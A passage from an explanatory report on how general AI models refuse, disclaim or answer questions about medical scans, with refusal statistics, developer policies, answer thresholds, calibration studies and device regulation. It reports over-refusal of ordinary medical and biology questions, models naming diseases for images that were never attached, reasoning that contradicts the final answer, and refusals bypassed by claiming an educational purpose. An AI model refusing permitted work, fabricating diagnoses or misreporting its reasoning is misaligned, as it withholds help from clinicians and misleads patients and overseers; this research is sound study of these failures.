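- *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* also counted advice to see a doctor, and found a disclaimer or such advice in 99% of replies.
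- In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, the study of low back pain, models gave disclaimers in 82.8% of replies to text questions but only 28% of replies about images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave none on the images. There were only five image questions.

### How often newer models refuse

Most of the newer models tested rarely refuse medical questions in text. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models 400 open questions in each of nine languages, and counted a reply as a refusal only if it declined outright and gave no useful information. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, mostly in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% (about 2 of 3,600), and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

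Claude Fable 5 is an exception on both text and images. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on eight sets of questions, four of them with images. It refused between 12.4% and 20.0% of the questions on three of the text sets, and 99.4% on the fourth, which was about rare diseases. Among the image sets, it refused 71 of 171 questions about microscope slides (41.5%) and 32 of 400 specialist exam questions with clinical images (8%). GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models seldom refused, though Claude Opus 4.8 declined 7% of one radiology set.

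Fable 5 itself apparently refused none of the 429 questions in the two radiology sets, since its refusals on the other six sets add up to 1,945, the study's reported total. Both sets include MRI slices along with CT scans and X-rays, but Okonkwo and colleagues do not give separate results for MRI.

These refusals probably have a different cause from GPT-4V's. For 87% of Fable 5's refusals on text questions from specialist exams, the API returned a refusal signal and no text, which suggests that a separate filter had stopped the request. Anthropic describes a biology and chemistry filter meant to keep the model from helping people make weapons. On the specialist exam questions with images, 62.5% of the refused questions were in basic science, compared with 13.6% of the rest. But most of the refused material was ordinary medicine, and Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether that filter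 was responsible.

Changing the prompt also helped far less than it had with GPT-4V. When the researchers removed the clinical role from the rare-disease prompt and asked again, Fable 5 answered only 9.3% of the questions it had refused. The study did not cover Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which Anthropic has released since.

Models can also refuse harmless requests in biology research. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these harmless prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusal rate did not consistently rise with risk. Safeguards against dangerous biology could block medical questions in a similar way, though these prompts were not about scans.

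Some refusals by newer models are clearly correct. *JMed48k* (2026) gave models questions from Japanese medical licensing exams with the images withheld. GPT-5 declined 11.2% of them and GPT-5 mini 20.3%, citing the missing image, while the other models almost never declined. Providing the images raised GPT-5 mini's score by 23.1 points when refusals counted as wrong, but by 12.2 points when they were excluded.

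In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) ran a similar test with brain MRI. Each prompt claimed that an image was attached when none was, and most prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to diagnose all 1,300 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined. GPT-5.4 almost always declined when the prompt gave no patient details, but when those details were included, it named a disease in 68% of replies for white patients, 54% for Black patients and 33% for patients described as "brown".

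In Vohra's test of skin images, small changes of wording still affected whether Claude declined. When told that the user was a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. When the prompt said "skin lesion" instead, it declined every time. In 62 of the 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no image but still named a disease in the diagnosis field, so a researcher who read only the reasoning would have counted those replies as refusals.

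No published study appears to have counted how often GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 refuses real ultrasound or MRI images. The closest counts are for older models, such as GPT-4o's 28% refusal rate on brain MRI slices in late 2024.

### What developers now say about reading scans

Developers still advise against using their general models to read scans, most of them in their rules for users. OpenAI says in its developer guide, which covers GPT-6 Astra, that the model is not suitable for interpreting specialised medical images such as CT scans. It tells ordinary users the same in its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*.

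OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, say that none of its services are intended for diagnosis or treatment. They are stricter about ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to hospitals, and forbid customers to use it "to analyze medical images." Customers must also check its output and use their own professional judgement.

These rules bind customers and do not necessarily change what the model says. OpenAI's *Usage policies* from October 2025 forbid tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. OpenAI denied rumours that ChatGPT would therefore stop answering medical questions. Its head of medical AI, Karan Singhal, said the model's behaviour had not changed, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

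Anthropic sets slightly different limits. According to its developer guide, *Vision*, Claude can analyse general medical images but is not designed to interpret complex diagnostic scans. Anthropic's usage policy allows medical uses under conditions. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such policies, the version in force since 12 November 2026 requires that a qualified person review the AI's medical recommendations and that users be told AI is involved.

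Google's developer terms were the strictest of the three. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) prohibited any use in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, and a copy from April 2025 still contained that clause. Yet that same spring, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google offered under those terms, interpreted chest X-rays for Sharma and colleagues and included a disclaimer in about two-thirds of its replies.

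## Do refusals make the models safer, or only less useful to clinicians?

A refusal protects a patient only if the model's answer would have been wrong, and GPT-4V did not reliably refuse the images it would have misread. A model could refuse selectively if it recognised its own likely errors, but models' stated confidence about medical images is often a poor guide to whether they are right.

### The case for refusing

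Clinicians found dangerous advice in nearly half of GPT-4V's early replies. Senkaiahliyan, Toma and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) Unsuitable for Clinical Care and Education*, collected medical images from public websites, including chest X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings and photographs of patients. Three were brain MRI images and none were ultrasound. The researchers prompted the model to act as an expert tutor and explain to a medical student what the image indicated. Two senior surgical residents and a board-certified internist rated the replies with the correct diagnosis in front of them.

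GPT-4V read 15 of 69 images correctly and gave correct advice about them. The raters judged its advice dangerous in 30 cases. On a separate set of 24 heart tracings, a heart-rhythm specialist found dangerous advice in 9 replies and rated none of them as competent as the automatic reading that standard machines print.

The figures are rough. The published list adds up to 63 images, so the 69 probably counts replies, since some images had more than one prompt. None of the three main raters was a radiologist. They answered yes or no to "Was the advice given dangerous?", and the paper doesn't define "dangerous" or explain how the three raters' answers were combined.

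Even so, if GPT-4V had refused all 69 times, it would have withheld 15 good replies and 30 dangerous ones. Refusing everything would have been better unless the benefit of a good reply was more than twice the harm of a dangerous one. This comparison leaves out the replies that were wrong but not dangerous.

Senkaiahliyan and colleagues tested the model during its first, limited release. They write that OpenAI seems to have since added guardrails that keep replies about medical images general and descriptive, but they did not repeat the test.

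Requiring a model to answer every time also has risks. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 10,675 chest X-rays, 2,379 of which showed a collapsed lung. The models had to reply with only 1 if they saw or strongly suspected a collapsed lung, or 0 if not. They correctly answered 0 for more than 90% of the normal X-rays but missed roughly two-thirds or more of the collapsed lungs. The researchers list the reply format as a limitation because it left the models no way to express doubt.

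### What a refusal costs

A radiologist can check a wrong answer against the image and discard it. If the model suggests gallstones, checking the gallbladder takes seconds. A refusal gives the radiologist nothing to check. But Huppertz and colleagues warn that doctors may come to rely too much on a model's suggestions, and a tired doctor might accept a wrong one.

Refusals also hide what a model can do. On 1,273 text questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Claude Fable 5 scored 79.7% when refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% on the questions it answered. It missed 258 questions, 222 of them by refusing. Okonkwo and colleagues compared these misses with the results of GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models, and found that all three had answered the same 215 of the 258 correctly. Even if those 215 include all 36 questions that Fable 5 answered wrongly, the other three models all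 got at least 179 of the 222 refused questions (81%) right.

The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On harder text questions from specialist exams, only 13% of Fable 5's misses were questions that the other models all got right. On the rare-disease questions, a reworded prompt got Fable 5 to answer 104 that it had refused before, and its first diagnosis was right in 39% of them. The other models' first diagnoses were right in 21% to 28% of the full set. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 104 may have been easier than the rest, but Fable 5 could clearly diagnose some of the cases it had refused.

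### When should a model answer?

In the earlier example of trainers' ratings, a model gained by answering only when its chance of being right was above 75%. More generally, if a correct answer is worth *b*, a wrong one −*h* and a refusal zero, a model with a chance *p* of being right gains *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* on average by answering. Answering is therefore better than refusing only when *p* is greater than *h* / (*b* + *h*).

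If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%. The table applies both thresholds to GPT-4V's accuracy on the emergency images in Brin and colleagues' test.

| | Chance of being right | Average value of answering if *h* = *b* | Average value of answering if *h* = 4*b* |
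|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 66.7% | +0.33*b* | −0.67*b* |
| Ultrasound | 9.1% | −0.82*b* | −3.55*b* |

On ultrasound, GPT-4V should have refused under either assumption. On X-rays, the right policy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies with who is asking and what is at stake. The rule treats a missed tumour and an unnecessary follow-up scan as equally harmful, although a missed tumour does far more harm.

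A refusal can also help or harm the patient. If its value is *r*, the threshold becomes (*h* + *r*) / (*b* + *h*). Suppose a wrong answer is still four times as bad as a right one is good. If a refusal leads a frightened patient to stay at home, *r* might be −*b*, and the threshold drops to 60%, low enough for GPT-4V to answer the X-ray questions. If it sends the patient to a radiologist, *r* might be +0.5*b*, and the threshold rises to 90%.

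*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence threshold in test questions, to tell the model how sure it must be before answering. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points at a threshold *t*, which is 1 point at 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, apparently by mistake.) A model with an accurate estimate of its chance of being right could then use the same rule at every threshold, answering when its chance is above the threshold and replying "I don't know" when it is below.

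Most published scores don't reward this. As *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out, overall accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and the hallucination rate counts it as a right one. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate scores a refusal halfway between a right and a wrong answer, which is the rule above with *h* = *b*.

### Refusals have to fall on likely errors

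Suppose a model would read 60 of 100 scans correctly, but it refuses 40 of the 100 at random. On average it withholds 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so its accuracy on the scans it answers is still 60%. If each right answer counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1 (*h* = *b*), the total value falls from 60 − 40 = 20 to 36 − 24 = 12. If the model had instead refused the 40 scans it would have misread, the total would be 60.

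Random refusals help when errors are very harmful. With *h* = 4*b*, they improve the total from −100 to −60, but refusing all 100 scans would raise it to zero.

GPT-4V's refusals were only loosely related to its errors. In the Aachen test it refused X-rays more often than MRI images, although it was better at diagnosing X-rays from the image alone (16.7% correct, against 3.3% for MRI). More appropriately, it refused more often when it had no information about the patient, and its accuracy was lower in those cases (8.3%, against 29.1% with that information). The NEJM quiz questions it skipped were only slightly harder for people than the rest.

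A direct check is to make the model answer the questions it refused. *JMed48k* does this for the GPT-5 models, which sometimes declined to answer when the image was missing, and scores the refused questions using the models' accuracy when forced to guess. Huppertz and colleagues did not report GPT-4V's accuracy on the images it had first refused.

Researchers call this problem selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the penalties for errors and rejections. The standard tool is the risk–coverage curve, which plots coverage, the share of questions the model answers, against risk. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) allows more than one definition of risk, and the simplest is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, researchers set a confidence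 threshold, count the answers above it, and repeat this at other thresholds, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes.

The table shows ten invented scans, sorted by the model's stated confidence. Each row gives the result if the model answers that scan and all those above it and refuses the rest.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk | Total value if *h* = *b* | Total value if *h* = 4*b* |
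|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Right | 10% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 92% | Right | 20% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 88% | Wrong | 30% | 33% | 1 | −2 |
| 84% | Right | 40% | 25% | 2 | −1 |
| 76% | Right | 50% | 20% | 3 | 0 |
| 71% | Wrong | 60% | 33% | 2 | −4 |
| 62% | Right | 70% | 29% | 3 | −3 |
| 55% | Wrong | 80% | 38% | 2 | −7 |
| 43% | Wrong | 90% | 44% | 1 | −11 |
| 30% | Wrong | 100% | 50% | 0 | −15 |

If the model answers every case, the risk is 50%. Refusing the five least confident cases cuts it to 20%, because the model is more confident in most of its right answers than in most of its wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the risk would stay at about 50% however many cases the model refused. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Here the area is roughly the average of the risk column, 27%.

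In this example, when *h* = 4*b*, the rule is to answer only when confidence is above 80%. Four scans meet that threshold, but answering them gives a total value of −1 because only three of the four answers are right, an accuracy of 75%. The best policy was to answer two. A model therefore needs confidence scores that rank its answers well and also match how often it is right.

A model trained to refuse, with no threshold to adjust, has only one coverage (the share of cases it answers) and one error rate at that coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* therefore compares methods at the same coverage. If a model refuses 43% of images, the fair comparison is with a method that answers only the 57% it is most confident about.

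### Does stated confidence track accuracy?

In the Aachen test, fewer than half of GPT-4V's diagnoses were right even when it rated its confidence at 8 out of 10, the highest rating it gave.

Newer models do better on some tests. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 multiple-choice cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Every case included ultrasound images, and 26 also had MRI. The society's subscribers, mostly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59%.

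The team asked each model each question 20 times, requested a confidence percentage with every answer, and counted how often the model gave its most common answer. They also calculated a combined score by multiplying an answer's frequency by its average stated confidence. The table shows how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones, as an AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Model | First answer right | Confidence stated with the first answer | Agreement across 20 answers | Combined score |
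|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The most accurate model's stated confidence was the least informative, barely better than chance, but the consistency of its repeated answers was a good guide to whether it was right. Consistency did not reveal every error, because a model can repeat the same mistake 20 times. The method is also slow. Twenty answers from GPT-5 took about 29 minutes per case, though Han and colleagues think ten are enough. They devised the combined score after collecting the data, so it needs testing on new cases.

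On plain X-rays, older general models were much worse. Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether 2,298 wrist X-rays from 1,000 children showed a fracture. Half of the children had one. The three models diagnosed 50% to 55% of the children correctly, while a specialised network trained on the same collection diagnosed 82% correctly. Gemini gave 90% confidence for 99.4% of the images. Claude's average confidence was 79% whether it was right or wrong, and GPT-4o's was higher when it was wrong (65%) than when it was right (56%).

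Open models tend to be overconfident as well. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight of them on radiology questions and estimated confidence from repeated answers. The largest Qwen3-VL model was right 65% of the time, but its average confidence was 95%. Larger versions were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped.

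Platt scaling, a standard correction that learns from past answers how accurate each confidence level is, reduced the calibration error of the models' stated confidence from 0.24 to 0.04 on questions with a fixed set of answers. But it can't change how the answers rank by confidence, so a confident mistake still ranks above a hesitant correct answer. To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether the answer depended on the image. This raised AUROC, which measures the quality of that ranking, by an average of 5.3 points across the eight models.

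Other teams have tried to make the model's own stated confidence more accurate. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) threatened four small models with punishment for confident errors, challenged their answers, and had a second language model reassess their confidence. This reduced calibration error by about 40%, but the confidence still hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55 to 0.59). Retraining may do more. In *Just how sure are you?*, Carman (2026) fine-tuned MedGemma and a small Qwen model to state their confidence more accurately, which reduced calibration error by at least 60% and improved the separation of right from wrong answers by at least 26%.

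In practice, a hospital needs to know how many answers it could accept unchecked. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, looked for confidence thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below a set limit, with 95% certainty. They used five open models and a range of questions, including the SLAKE collection about CT, MRI and X-ray images.

With errors limited to 20%, the best ready-made confidence measure let a hospital accept 11.5% of SLAKE answers using one threshold for all five models. For each of the three most accurate models on its own, the hospital could accept about half of the answers. Retraining one confidence measure on 500 local questions, and setting the threshold with another 500, raised the share accepted under a shared threshold from 6.8% to 37.6%. With a 10% limit, no shared threshold worked on any collection, and with a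 5% limit nothing worked. An error rate of one in five is far too high for unchecked medical answers, so someone would still have to check nearly all of them.

### Alternatives to refusing

A model that described what it sees and left the diagnosis to a doctor would still pass on many of the same errors. Only 39% of the findings that GPT-4V reported in the Aachen test were there, and Jin and colleagues found errors in its image descriptions more often than in any other part of its explanations. A radiologist can compare the description with the image, but a patient could not spot the errors.

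A model could also give a ranked list of diagnoses with a confidence for each. When GPT-4V had some information about the patient, its list included the right diagnosis for 63.6% of the Aachen images, more than twice as often as it ranked that diagnosis first. Huppertz and colleagues did not measure whether such a list would help doctors choose the right diagnosis. The confidence figures would help only if they were informative. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains report-writing models to state their confidence accurately, so that radiologists know which statements to check first. The training substantially improved calibration on a test set, but this does not yet show that radiologists catch more errors.

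In practice, the most common alternative to refusing is to refer the user to a person, usually with a line advising them to see a doctor. That line carries little information when a model adds it to nearly every reply. Referral is more useful when it is selective, as in the work of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, where the software accepts the confident answers and a person reviews the rest.

A model can also hand a question to another model. According to Anthropic's release documents, questions that trigger Fable 5's safeguards go to Claude Opus 4.8. But when Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5 through the API, the response to every refused question was labelled as Fable 5's and contained no answer. A working handover would have lost little accuracy on the licensing questions, since Opus 4.8 got 95% of them right.

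Under the rule above, it makes sense for a model to answer professionals more readily than patients, because a professional can catch a wrong answer before it does harm, which makes *h* smaller. But a chatbot can't verify who is typing. The Aachen team overcame GPT-4V's most persistent refusals by saying that the question was for education, and a patient could type the same thing.

Patients open 44% of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does, and some take them to a chatbot, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026). In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how three models answer simulated patient questions about written reports, including reports of MRI and ultrasound scans. Answering questions about a report is easier than reading the images, and Grok and Claude 3.5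 Sonnet gave accurate, complete answers about 94% to 95% of the time. But nearly nine in ten of the clinically significant errors came with a stated confidence of 8 or more out of 10.

Giving the models the patient's age, sex, race and insurance slightly raised the risk of a poor answer. In one case, when given the patient's age as 87, Grok explained how a rib fracture heals, although the report had not confirmed any fracture. Without those details, it had correctly answered that the report mentioned none.

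None of these studies gave the same scans to patients and to doctors under different rules for how the model answers. Researchers have tested the accuracy of descriptions, lists and confidence thresholds on stored cases, but have rarely tested how people use them.

### How medical device rules treat a diagnosis

In both the US and the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. In the US, products intended to diagnose disease count as devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided they can review the reasons for themselves, but it did not exempt software intended to analyse medical images or software that advises patients. A company therefore generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a program intended to name the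 disease on an MRI scan.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 takes a similar approach. Software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, the second of four main risk classes. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upward, an independent body must assess the product before it goes on sale. Under the regulation, general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in healthcare.

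These rules give the developers of general models a strong reason to say that their products are not for diagnosis, as OpenAI's service terms do. They do not require a model to refuse. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 interpreted mammograms without any disclaimers, while OpenAI's written position stayed the same. Refusals may help a company show that it does not intend its chatbot for diagnosis, but that link is an inference.

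A company's disclaimers have limits, because US regulators can also look at its advertising. If another company builds a scan reader on top of a general model and sells it for diagnosis, that second company is responsible for meeting the medical device rules.

As a result, a developer can offer a chatbot that will name a tumour on request without showing a regulator how often it is right, while the maker of a specialised program has to supply evidence for one stated use.

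### Specialised software in a trial

The best evidence that specialised software helps patients comes from breast screening in Sweden. In a trial of about 106,000 women, software scored each mammogram in one group for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with the software's marks to help them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software.

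Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with the software detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screening rounds were 12% less common in the software group, a difference that could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that the software cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

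The Swedish software handled uncertainty differently from the chatbots. Two radiologists read the images if its score was high and one if it was low, so the software never had to either give a patient a diagnosis or refuse to. The trial tested it on one question about one kind of X-ray, so the result is weak evidence about ultrasound or MRI. None of the general models in the studies above has gone through a comparable trial.
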